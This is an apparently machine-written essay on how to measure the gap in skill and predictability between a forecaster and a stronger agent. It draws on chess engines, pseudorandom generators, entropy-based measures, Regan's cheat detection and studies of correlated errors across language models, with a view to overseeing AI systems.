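A program can do far better with a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) describes the one in Jax, a software library for machine learning, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the key and outputs the results. A generator is cryptographically secure if no efficient test can tell its output from real coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some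 fixed power of the key's length.) Equivalently, no efficient predictor that has seen the string so far can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

Suppose a chess program uses such a generator, with a 128-bit key, to pick its moves. For simplicity, suppose also that it always has 16 legal moves and uses four bits of the generator's output to choose one, ignoring the position. The program is deterministic, and anyone with the key can forecast every move, so its target entropy is zero. Without the key, a predictor can in practice do no better than give each move a probability of 1/16, which results in a loss of 4 bits per move, all of it excess.

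This is twice the excess of the deterministic engine described earlier, yet a club player would beat the program nearly every time. Excess cross-entropy alone therefore doesn't measure skill.

The key is also random, but even if its entropy is counted as the target's, it contains only 128 bits. Over 1,000 moves the predictor's surprisals add up to 4,000 bits, so at least 3,872 of them are still excess. A predictor with unlimited computing power could avoid most of this excess by trying every possible key and discarding those that disagreed with the moves so far. After about 35 moves it would almost certainly have only the right key left, and it would forecast the rest of the game perfectly.

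Programs like this one are common. Finzi and colleagues point out that sampling from a model uses a pseudorandom generator, so the whole process is deterministic. The same is true of any game-playing program that gets its randomness from a seed. If we rerun such a program with the same seed, we find no target entropy and count all of the surprise as excess. If we change the seed each time, we count much of the surprise as target entropy. For the chess program with a secret key, the excess is 4 bits under the first procedure and zero under the second.

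### Randomness relative to the observer

The usual definition of entropy doesn't account for how hard it is to work something out, so a secret key counts as known whenever someone could in principle find it. Several groups have proposed definitions for observers with limited computing power.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a *predictive family*, written V, which is the set of forecasting methods that the observer is able to use. For an outcome Y and some information X, the *V-entropy* is the lowest average surprisal that any method in the family achieves:

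H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over methods f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

(Strictly, it is the limit that the methods approach, if no single one reaches it.) The *V-information* that X carries about Y is how much X lowers this figure:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Enlarging the family of prediction methods can never raise the V-entropy, and if the family contains every possible method, V-entropy equals ordinary entropy. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages contain a lot of ordinary information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they carry almost no V-information for an observer who can't break the code. Decrypting them creates usable information, although it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

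With this definition, we can divide a predictor's surprise into three parts:

cross-entropy = H + (H_V − H) + (cross-entropy − H_V)

Here H is the target's entropy. The middle term is the surprise beyond H that no predictor with the same limits could avoid, and the last term is the surprise that this predictor could have avoided within those limits. Say a club player has a cross-entropy of 2 bits against a deterministic engine, so H is 0, and the best forecasting method open to any club player with an hour per move would have 1.5. Then 0.5 bits are due to the player's own poor forecasting and 1.5 to the limits of club players. A measure of the capability gap should estimate the 1.5 bits.

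For neural networks, we can estimate the V-entropy by training the best forecaster we can find within the family. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from a sample is close to the true value if the family is simple enough and its surprisals are bounded. The error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. We have nothing comparable for people, because we can't search through every way a club player might think about a position.

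*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases. Its value is negative when the observer would have predicted the outcome better by ignoring the information, much as AlphaGo's model of human players would have predicted move 37 better by guessing at random.

The middle term also has a precise meaning in cryptography. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) extends a theorem by Vadhan and Zheng about the smallest excess that efficient predictors can reach. If no efficient predictor can get its excess below k bits, we could replace the target with one that has k bits more entropy without any efficient observer noticing, and the converse also holds. The excess that efficient predictors can't remove therefore equals how much more random the target looks to them than it is. For the program with the secret key, k is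 about 4 bits once its first few dozen moves have determined the key, and the replacement is a program that rolls dice.

Accuracy doesn't separate the target's randomness from the predictor's shortfall. An efficient predictor is right one time in 16 against either program, but its excess is 4 bits against the generator and zero against the dice. Hu and Vadhan observe that a target can have high entropy and still count as easy if an efficient program can imitate its probabilities.

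These theorems concern what happens as problems grow without limit, but a real predictor has a definite size. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by defining a target as "KL-hard to sample" at size t and threshold δ if every circuit of size t or less has an excess above δ. A claim that an AI system is unpredictable would be much clearer if it included a predictor size and a threshold.

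None of this separates a brilliant engine from one that uses a secret key, because both can have a large middle term. Finzi and colleagues come closer with a quantity they call *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". Consider all the programs that assign probabilities to some data and run within a time limit T. For each one, add the program's length in bits to its expected surprisal on the data, and choose the program P* with the smallest total. Then

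epiplexity = the length of P*

time-bounded entropy = the expected surprisal of P*

Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with a given amount of computing time can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy is the part that still looks random to that observer. The length of the forecaster's program matters because the program could otherwise store the answers.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Over 1,000 moves, the moves of the program with the secret key would have close to 4,000 bits of apparent randomness and almost nothing for a predictor to learn, although their actual entropy is only the 128 bits of the key.

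They also tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. They used three rules, all deterministic and about equally simple to write down. They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, so it had high time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity. On rule 54, the models kept improving as they got more computing power, and the epiplexity was high.

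This suggests a test for targets that we can't predict. If the excess stays the same however much we train the predictor, the target may be using something like a secret key. If it falls steadily, the target's behavior has structure that the weaker predictor was missing. By this test, the strong players in Maia-3's data look more like rule 54 than rule 30, since predictions of their moves keep improving as the networks get larger. However, a skilled target that was far enough ahead might look like rule 30 to every predictor we have enough compute to train.

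Epiplexity is also hard to measure. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Their simpler estimate, which they admit is a heuristic, adds up how far the network's surprisal during training exceeds its final level. This estimate is typically several times larger than their more rigorous one, which takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The two usually rank datasets similarly, but this isn't guaranteed.

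Even a perfect measurement of epiplexity wouldn't measure skill. A chess program could use rule 54 to pick its moves. A predictor that studied the program would have plenty to learn and would keep improving with more computing power, but the program would lose to almost anyone who knows how to play.

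## How often the predicted move is the move played

Studies of human chess usually report how often the predictor's first choice is the move the player made, which is a simpler measure than cross-entropy. This share is the *move agreement rate*. If a club player predicts an engine's move in each of 200 positions and is right in 70, the rate is 35 percent. The measure suits human predictors because they don't have to give probabilities.

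We can count successes more loosely by giving credit if the move is among the predictor's first few choices, although this also helps a random guesser, who is right 15 percent of the time with three guesses among 20 moves. We can also give credit for any move as good as the predicted one. Kenneth Regan's *Four Data Science Curveballs* (2016) reports that chess engines give their two best moves exactly the same value in 8 to 10 percent of positions. The engine still has to list one of them first, and if the player chooses the other, a strict count treats the prediction as wrong.

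*Expected accuracy* is the average probability that the predictor gave to the move played. This scoring rule rewards a predictor for claiming to be certain, so it would be a bad basis for paying a human forecaster.

### Equal agreement, unequal surprise

Suppose an engine has 20 legal moves in a position that keeps recurring. It plays its favorite half the time and another move 40 percent of the time, and divides the remaining 10 percent evenly among the other 18. Three forecasters all know which move is the favorite and predict it, so each has an agreement rate of 50 percent.

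| Forecast | Agreement rate | Move is among first two choices | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on the favorite, 40% on the runner-up, 10% spread over 18 moves | 50% | 90% | 1.78 |
| 50% on the favorite, 50% spread over 19 moves | 50% | 53% | 3.12 |
| 99% on the favorite, 1% spread over 19 moves | 50% | 53% | 5.45 |

The forecasters with no second choice pick one at random. The overconfident forecaster has a higher cross-entropy than a blind guesser, who would have 4.32 bits and an agreement rate of only 5 percent. The agreement rate depends only on the top-ranked move, so it can't distinguish a forecaster who has narrowed the choice to two moves from one who has no idea what the engine will play when it doesn't play its usual move.

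The ranking of real predictors can also depend on the measure. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes a chess network that people can steer with instructions in English. On a test set of blitz games, the network's first choice matched 55.5 percent of human moves, and the network gave the moves played an average probability of 42.2 percent. After further training that included information about the players' clocks, the match rate fell to 54.7 percent and the average probability rose to 43.8 percent. The differences are small, but anyone choosing between the two versions would have to decide which measure matters.

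### Playing well and predicting well

An engine can match weak players' moves about as often as strong players' moves, so agreement is a poor measure of the capability gap. In the original Maia study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested engines on nine sets of positions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each set contained about 500,000 positions from 10,000 games. A version of Leela with an internal rating of 2700 matched about 40 percent of the moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Leela's internal ratings aren't on the Lichess scale, so we can't state its gap to any of these groups in Elo points. But if this version was stronger than all the players, its gap to the 1100-rated players was 800 points larger than its gap to the 1900-rated players. Stockfish at depth 15 matched the 1900-rated players more often than the 1100-rated players, but only by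 5 percentage points.

If each side predicts the other by naming its own best move, both are right equally often. The 40 percent is therefore also how often an 1100-rated player would correctly forecast this version of Leela, at least in positions from games like his own. A 1900-rated player would do no better with this method, even though he would beat the 1100-rated player nearly every time. Because the rate is the same in both directions, we can't tell from it alone which side is stronger.

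The rate at which Leela matches human moves hasn't changed much as the engine has improved. In 2020, the best version matched 46 percent of human moves. Siu and Istead tested a recent Leela network without search, and it matched 43 percent on the full benchmark from the original Maia study and 41 percent on the blitz games.

Agreement does fall with the gap if we compare versions of the same program. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had each of their models choose a move in every test position, and counted how often each pair chose the same one:

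| Version | Compared with, from nearest to farthest in strength | Agreement (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1300, 1500, 1700, 1900 | 79, 74, 69, 65 |
| Leela 3200 | Leela 2700, 2200, 1600, 1000 | 62, 48, 36, 28 |
| Stockfish depth 15 | Stockfish depth 11, 9, 5, 1 | 69, 63, 47, 45 |

Within each row, the agreement rates correctly rank the other versions by how far they are from the first, but this doesn't work across families. Stockfish at depth 15 agreed with the Maia network for 1900-rated amateurs 46 percent of the time, almost as often as with the strongest Leela (47 percent). A rate of 47 percent could therefore mean a large gap within one family or a modest gap between two programs that choose their moves differently.

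A network trained to predict human moves matches them much more often than one trained to win. For players rated 1100 to 1900, every Maia network predicted moves better than every version of Leela and Stockfish. The lowest accuracy of any Maia network was 46 percent, when the one trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This equaled the highest accuracy of any version of Leela or Stockfish. Leela can go from random moves to a superhuman rating of about 3000 by training on 12 million games. Each Maia network trained on the same number of amateur games, and predicted best for players rated close to those it trained on.

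The same lesson holds for later predictors. These are the fuller results of the comparison by Monroe and colleagues on 884,049 positions, with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points:

| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Agreement with human moves (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | 92 | 51.6 |
| Maia-2 | 23 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175,000 | 53.7 |
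| Allie, without search | 355 | 55.7 |
| Allie, with search | 355 | 55.9 |
| Maia-3, smallest version listed | 5 | 55.4 |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 | 57.1 |

Maia-3 leads the previous best by 1.2 points, which is well outside the margin of error, and the original Maia of 2020 by 5.5 points. Further gains may be harder to find if much of the remaining error comes from the players' own inconsistency.

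All these targets are human, and many are weak. Monroe and colleagues also trained small networks to predict a much stronger target, Leela playing against itself with a search of 600 positions per move. A network with 4 million parameters and no search picked this superhuman engine's preferred move 58.5 percent of the time. That is about as often as Maia-3 agrees with people, though the positions were different, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The network was far from a strong player. It solved 64 percent of a set of chess puzzles, while a larger network trained on the same engine's games solved 93.5 percent. A weak player can clearly predict a strong one fairly well if it has studied enough of the strong player's games. A club player meeting the engine for the first time has had no such training, which would partly explain a low agreement rate.

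### Players who agree with the engine too often

Regan uses agreement with a chess engine to look for players who cheat by getting moves from a computer. Strong players often find the engine's move, and anyone can find it when the position has one obvious recapture, so a high agreement rate isn't proof of cheating. He therefore estimates how often a player with a given rating would choose the engine's move in the same positions, and checks whether the actual rate is much higher.

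The engine begins by giving a value to every move. Write δᵢ for how much worse move i is than the best move, after an adjustment for how lopsided the position is. Regan's model then relates the probability pᵢ that the player chooses move i to the probability p₁ of the best move:

h(pᵢ) / h(p₁) = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

The numbers s and c depend on the player's skill, and the function h rescales the probabilities. The simplest choice is h(p) = p, although Regan considers it a bad one and prefers functions such as the logarithm. With h(p) = p and c = 1, a player with s = 0.5 would choose a move half a pawn worse than the best about 37 percent as often as the best move. A stronger player with s = 0.25 would choose it 14 percent as often.

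Regan fits the model to games by players of known rating. His main training sets contain 1.15 million moves by players rated from 1050 to 2800, in steps of 50. Adding up p₁ over a player's positions gives the expected number of agreements. The model also gives a margin of error, adjusted because consecutive moves aren't independent.

Suppose the model expects a player to agree with the engine in 50 percent of 400 positions. If the moves were independent, the standard deviation of the agreement rate would be 2.5 percentage points. An actual rate of 60 percent would be four standard deviations above the expected rate, which happens by chance about once in 30,000 tests. This is strong evidence against one suspect, but a federation that tested 100,000 honest players should expect about three such results.

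Unlike raw agreement, this procedure doesn't make an honest player look suspicious after a game full of forced moves, because those moves raise the expected rate of agreement along with the actual one. The model can also estimate the player's rating from the moves. The procedure comes closer than anything else in chess to turning agreement into a measure of capability, but it depends on an evaluator that is better than the player. Regan can rely on engines because they are far stronger than any human. Nobody has a comparable evaluator for the strongest engine, or for an AI system whose work people can't check.

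Even with a good engine as the judge, the order in which it lists tied moves affects how often its first move is the move played. When an engine gave two moves exactly the same value and the player chose one of them, it was the one listed first 57 to 59 percent of the time. When the first move was better by a hundredth of a pawn, players chose it only 53 to 55 percent of the time. Regan attributes this to the way engines sort moves. An engine searches to increasing depths and moves a candidate to the top of the list only if its value is strictly higher, so the move listed first in a tie has usually looked better at shallow depths. People apparently find such moves more attractive too.

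Players rated above 2700 found the best move about 70 percent of the time when its value rose little as the engine searched deeper, but only 30 percent of the time when its value rose a great deal. This fits the idea behind Vingean uncertainty, since the moves that even elite players miss tend to be those whose merit can be seen only by looking further ahead.

Players of every rating agreed with an engine 2 to 3 percentage points more often when it was set to report only its best line of play than when it was set to report several. This difference is about twice Maia-3's lead over Allie, so two studies with different settings could easily produce different answers about which player is more predictable.

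There is also the question of which engine to use. Regan's undated essay *Predicating Predictivity* reports that the strong engines in his tests agree with each other only 75 to 80 percent of the time. A cheat who copied every move from one engine would still disagree with another about a fifth of the time. The essay proposes a test that doesn't depend on agreement with a particular engine:

z = (total score − expected total score) / standard deviation of the total score

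Here the score could be the surprisal of each move under the model of human players. The numerator then sums surprisal minus H(p), which we used earlier to check whether a predictor was overconfident. Regan tests the player instead of the predictor. He assumes that the model is right about honest players of a certain rating, so a large z suggests that this player isn't choosing moves the way they do. The essay describes the test as unfinished, partly because the model's own biases would have to be removed first.

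### Correcting for skill

Two good students who never speak to each other will give many of the same answers on a multiple-choice exam, because most of their answers are right. To know whether two agents think alike, we have to subtract the agreement that skill alone produces.

Suppose each of two agents is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the questions, and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. They therefore have the same result, right or wrong, on 82 percent of the questions. In general, for accuracies a and b, the expected agreement is

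c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Write c_obs for the agreement we observe. *Error consistency* is the excess over the expected figure, as a share of the largest excess possible:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two agents have the same result on 90 percent of the questions and the expected agreement is 82 percent, the agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each agent were right only half the time, the expected agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 90 percent would give 0.80. Raw agreement of 90 percent is therefore much stronger evidence of a connection when both agents are mediocre than when both are good.

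Suppose one agent copies the other's result on some fraction of the questions and works independently on the rest, with the same overall accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the error consistency then equals the fraction copied. The two agents above, with an error consistency of 0.44, behave as if one copied the other's result on 44 percent of the questions.

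The correction works less well when accuracies differ. If one agent is right 95 percent of the time and another 60 percent, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 35 percent of the questions, so their agreement can't exceed 65 percent. It also can't fall below 55 percent, and the expected figure is 59 percent. Error consistency must therefore lie between −0.10 and 0.15, even if the stronger agent is right on every question the weaker one gets right. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* notes that the possible range depends on the mismatch in accuracy, and that the measure is undefined if both agents are perfect. A low value between a person and a much stronger AI system might mean only that one of them is right far more often.

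The difference between two agents' accuracy on a test can't be larger than the share of questions they answer differently, because when they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Raw agreement of 90 percent therefore limits the difference to 10 percentage points. Low agreement doesn't show whether their accuracy differs, because two agents could each answer half the questions correctly, but opposite halves, and never agree.

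People of similar ability don't necessarily make the same mistakes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, a 2026 study of how vision models group shapes, ten people with accuracies from 59 to 84 percent took the same visual test. Error consistency averaged 0.49 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with distorted images, found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models. A value of 0.3 between a person and a machine would not be unusual between two people, so we need to know the human range before concluding that a machine's mistakes are unlike a person's.

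### Counting which mistake it was

Another weakness of error consistency is that it treats any two wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are always wrong, in different ways, would count as perfectly consistent. They require a measure of similarity to adjust for accuracy, count different wrong answers as disagreement, and use the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. By their reckoning, error consistency meets only the first requirement and raw agreement meets only the second. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is our excess cross-entropy, meets the second and third but not the first.

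Their own measure is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the products over all the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

Next, write P₁ and P₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the right answer. Two independent models would agree by chance at the rate

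c_exp = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

The last factor assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The final step is the same as before:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the earlier example, two models are each right on 90 percent of the questions, and they are either both right or both wrong on 90 percent. They must therefore both be right on 85 percent and both wrong on 5 percent. If each question has ten options and both models are always certain, CAPA is 0.47 when they choose the same wrong option every time both are wrong, and 0.21 when they always choose different wrong options. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

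Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be zero even when a model is compared with an exact copy of itself. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every question with two options. The observed agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the chance agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero. The formula in effect treats each model as drawing its answer at random, and two such draws are independent even when the models are identical. CAPA therefore mixes similarity with randomness, much as cross-entropy mixes the predictor's error with the target's entropy.

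### Do mistakes become more alike?

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, using two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the models in the same group that came from other developers, so that copies and closely related models wouldn't distort the result. The average rose strongly with accuracy, so the mistakes of capable models overlapped more than those of weak ones, beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

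If stronger models are also more confident, CAPA's odd behavior with uncertain models could explain some of this trend. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. They also found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that the difficulty of the remaining questions isn't the main cause. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

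*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the finding with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. It covers 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Pairs of accurate models chose the same wrong option more often than pairs of inaccurate ones. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

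Errors in the tests could produce part of this pattern. If the official answer to 2 percent of the questions is wrong, two models that know every correct answer will give the same answers to those questions and both be marked wrong. Their accuracy will be 98 percent and their error consistency will be 1. As models become more accurate, errors in the answer key could account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

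Research from 2026 confirms that models share mistakes but doesn't settle whether the overlap grows with capability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. The study attributes many of the shared errors to an attractive wrong option.

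Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers, when the danger in relying on several models is that they fail together. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. For the two models with 90 percent accuracy, at least one is wrong on 15 percent of the questions. If they share a wrong answer on 3 percent, the rate is 3/15, or 20 percent.

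Tieman and Markou also correct for chance differently from CAPA. They estimate how attractive each wrong answer is from the mistakes of all the other models, rather than assuming that errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If two wrong answers from other models coincide half the time, independent models would share a wrong answer in 0.5 × 0.01/0.19, or 2.6 percent, of the cases, and the corrected value is 0.18. Under CAPA's assumption of an even spread, a wrong answer that attracts every model looks like a special similarity between the two being compared.

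Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions, and still found more shared failures than chance would produce. They also compared patterns in the models' free-form writing by measuring how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together. The corrected value averaged 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 among the pairs with the least similar. This relationship held after they controlled for the models' accuracy, so style affects agreement separately from capability. Because of that control, their result neither confirms nor contradicts the trend that Goel and colleagues reported.

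Corrected figures are hard to compare between pairs at different levels of accuracy. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same CAPA can correspond to very different underlying correlations, depending on how often the agents approve the items they judge. Goel and colleagues also compared each model only with others in its group, so the trend concerns models of similar accuracy. If it holds, two strong models will predict each other's answers, including the wrong ones, better than their accuracy suggests, but we can't infer from this how well a weak model would predict either of them.

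## Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Two opponents can be equally hard to predict, move by move, and still differ greatly in strength. In a thought experiment from Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, you play chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. Another program, RandomBlue, has no chess knowledge of its own. In each position it picks a move at random, using the probabilities you would have written down for Deep Blue. If you thought Deep Blue had a 30 percent chance of recapturing, RandomBlue recaptures 30 percent of the time.

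Your forecast of the next move is the same whichever program you face, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Another version replaces the program with Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat. The forecaster, who plays about two games a year, gives a low probability to Kasparov opening by pushing his king's knight pawn two squares, which is a poor first move. The randomized player still makes that move occasionally, and is weaker than even the forecaster, who would always play the best move he could see.

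Even a good forecaster often can't tell a terrible move from a brilliant one, so he gives terrible moves some probability and the randomized player sometimes makes them. Suppose Kasparov sacrifices his queen in 1 percent of positions, only where it wins, and the forecaster can't tell which positions those are. A calibrated forecast then gives the sacrifice a 1 percent chance in every position. The randomized player also sacrifices its queen in 1 percent of positions, but it picks them at random and usually just loses the queen.

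A predictor with unlimited computing power couldn't expect such different results from the two players. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. You forecast the same move probabilities for Deep Blue and RandomBlue in every position, so you must give any particular game the same probability against either program. If you added up the probabilities of all the games you win, you would get the same chance of beating each program. In practice you can't do this sum, because with 20 legal moves per turn, a game of 40 moves by each side has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences. You instead predict the result from something like Deep Blue's record, and don't notice that this prediction contradicts your move forecasts. You would discover the contradiction if you played a few hundred games against RandomBlue and won most of them, because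 this would show that your move forecasts, taken together, describe a weak player.

### Good surprises and bad surprises

A move you thought unlikely should lower your estimate of RandomBlue's chance of winning but raise your estimate of Deep Blue's. Suppose you think that recapturing would give the program a 60 percent chance of winning, and that sacrificing its queen would give it 10 percent. If RandomBlue sacrifices the queen, you have learned only how the random draw came out, so you now give it a 10 percent chance. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If it sacrifices the queen, it must rate the sacrifice above the recapture, so you have probably missed something, and its chance of winning is probably above 60 percent.

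In this argument, Arbital sets aside exact ties between moves as unlikely, but Regan found that they are fairly common in chess. When two moves are tied for best, an unexpected move may be no better than the one you expected, so it shouldn't change your forecast of the result much.

You also have to know beforehand that the program is strong. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up a position that offered a decisive short-term advantage. According to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), Kasparov came to believe that the machine had something like human intuition. He had good reason to take it seriously, but a single surprising move could equally come from deep calculation or an accident.

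Online commenters on the Kasparov version proposed a variant in which Kasparov predicts his own moves. In every position, he states the probability that he would make each possible move, and a computer picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The computer would be as strong as Kasparov if his stated probabilities matched how often he really plays each move, or if he had solved chess and gave the right move 100 percent every time. Otherwise, the computer will sometimes make a move that he thought he might choose but would have rejected at the board, so he should win more often than he loses.

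The answer also depends on how long he gets for each position. With as much time as in a tournament game, he could decide on his move and assign it a probability of 100 percent. With ten seconds, he would have to spread the probability over several moves, and the copy would play worse than he does.

A commenter asked whether drawing one move at a time would spoil the copy's plans, since one move might prepare an attack that the next abandons. Forecasts that account for the earlier moves should mostly avoid this. Another commenter pointed out that an amateur's randomized copy of himself would reliably beat his randomized copy of Kasparov, because he knows his own play much better than Kasparov's.

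### Two kinds of surprise

The thought experiment suggests that we should measure the predictor's average surprisal at the target's moves separately from its average surprisal at the results of the target's games. To measure surprisal at results, we ask the predictor for probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss before each game and score them the same way as its forecasts of moves.

The table shows how this might look for a club player who predicts several opponents. The chess results use the Elo formula and ignore draws, and the move figures are only illustrations. The 2.5 bits come from the earlier forecast that gave half the probability to a recapture and a quarter to a check. If that forecast is calibrated, the strong engine and a RandomBlue built from that forecast both surprise the club player by 2.5 bits per move on average.

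| Target | Surprise per move (bits) | Surprise per result (bits) | Predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine 800 points stronger | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| RandomBlue, if 800 points weaker | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Player who picks legal moves at random | 4.3 | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Equally strong player | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Perfect tic-tac-toe player, against a perfect predictor | Up to 3.2 on the first move | 0 | 0.50 |

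The strong engine and RandomBlue have the same pair of numbers. Surprise at the result depends on the size of the skill gap but not its direction, since you can be as sure of beating a much weaker player as of losing to a much stronger one. We therefore also have to report the expected score.

We can also tell the two apart by recording, after each surprising move, whether the target went on to do better or worse than the predictor expected just before it. A strong engine should usually do better and RandomBlue worse. This check would be useful when the target has no rating, but it needs many games, because the result of one game is weak evidence about any single move.

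An agent's moves can be unpredictable without superior skill. No agent can be superhuman at tic-tac-toe, but every opening square leads to a draw with perfect play, so a perfect player could choose among all nine at random. No predictor could then get its average surprisal on that move below about 3.2 bits.

Surprise at the result also depends on what the predictor knows about the target's strength. Against a new engine of unknown rating, a cautious player might give each side a 50 percent chance, so either result would have a surprisal of 1 bit. After losing ten games, he would be much more certain of the next result, though the engine hasn't changed. If both players have reliable ratings, we can calculate the average surprise at the result from the difference between their ratings, so measuring it adds little.

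The essay *Vingean agency* describes a similar range of cases. At one end, Alice knows everything Bob knows and more. Bob can predict her actions only by asking what would serve her goals, and he expects her to do at least as well as the best plan he can think of. At the other end, Alice's behavior is so simple that Bob can predict it completely. If Bob learns enough to calculate what Alice will do, he no longer needs to reason from her goals. The essay gives the example of ants, which we can treat as finding the food in a house even if we could work out how they do it. *Relative Abstracted Agency* also orders the ways of modeling a target, from relying on its goals to simulating it, and the target's place in that order depends on who is modeling it.

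### The copying argument

Arbital argues that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. You can't play that well, so you can't predict its moves. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who distinguishes the creative unpredictability of intelligence from the noise of a random number generator.

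The argument is sound if the predictor can act on its predictions in the time allowed, will face the same situations as the target, and makes exact predictions. We can question each premise.

Anyone who worked out Deep Blue's moves by hand would lose on time if he tried to play that way. For this reason, Arbital says that the programmers of a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". Someone with a second copy of the program, on the same hardware and with the same settings, might predict every move without being any good at chess. If he can also use the copy during play, he and the copy together are as strong as the target, so the argument that a predictor must play as well as its target holds for the pair. The argument fails whenever the predictor has more time or better tools for predicting than for playing.

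Outside chess, knowing what to do may not be enough to do it. A tennis fan may know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve. A small shop might predict a supermarket's price cuts but go bankrupt if it matched them. In these cases the capability gap is in strength or money, so it needn't make the stronger side unpredictable.

A player who has studied how an engine answers one opening as Black may predict those replies perfectly, but this wouldn't help him choose moves as White, or in an opening he has never seen. Accurate predictions in a narrow set of situations therefore show only that the predictor could match the target in those situations. An AI system may also act on documents or sensor readings that its overseer can't see, so the overseer could fail to predict it even if he is just as capable.

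The argument in its original form requires exact predictions that are always right. A driver can predict that a mechanic will open the hood and probably pick up a wrench, but he can't fix the car by following predictions that vague. Even predictions of particular moves are rarely right every time, and the argument doesn't cover a player who is right 95 percent of the time.

The argument is also consistent with equally skilled players being unable to predict each other. To foresee all of an opponent's moves, a player would have to know the opponent's habits and mistakes as well as the best moves. Predicting an opponent perfectly could therefore require more skill than beating him.

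### How much unpredictability a gap requires

The result below allows predictions to be approximate instead of exact. We derive it from two standard inequalities, not from experiments on chess.

A copying player, such as RandomBlue, draws each move from the predictor's probabilities. The copying player and the target each play the same opponent, and each game gets a score from 0 to 1. The difference between their expected scores is d. K is the predictor's average total excess cross-entropy per game the target plays, in nats. Excess cross-entropy is the predictor's surprise minus the target's own randomness.

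The *chain rule* lets us add up the excess move by move. A game's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the opponent's moves have the same probabilities whether the target or the copying player is playing, so they cancel. K is therefore the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target's distribution over whole games and the copying player's.

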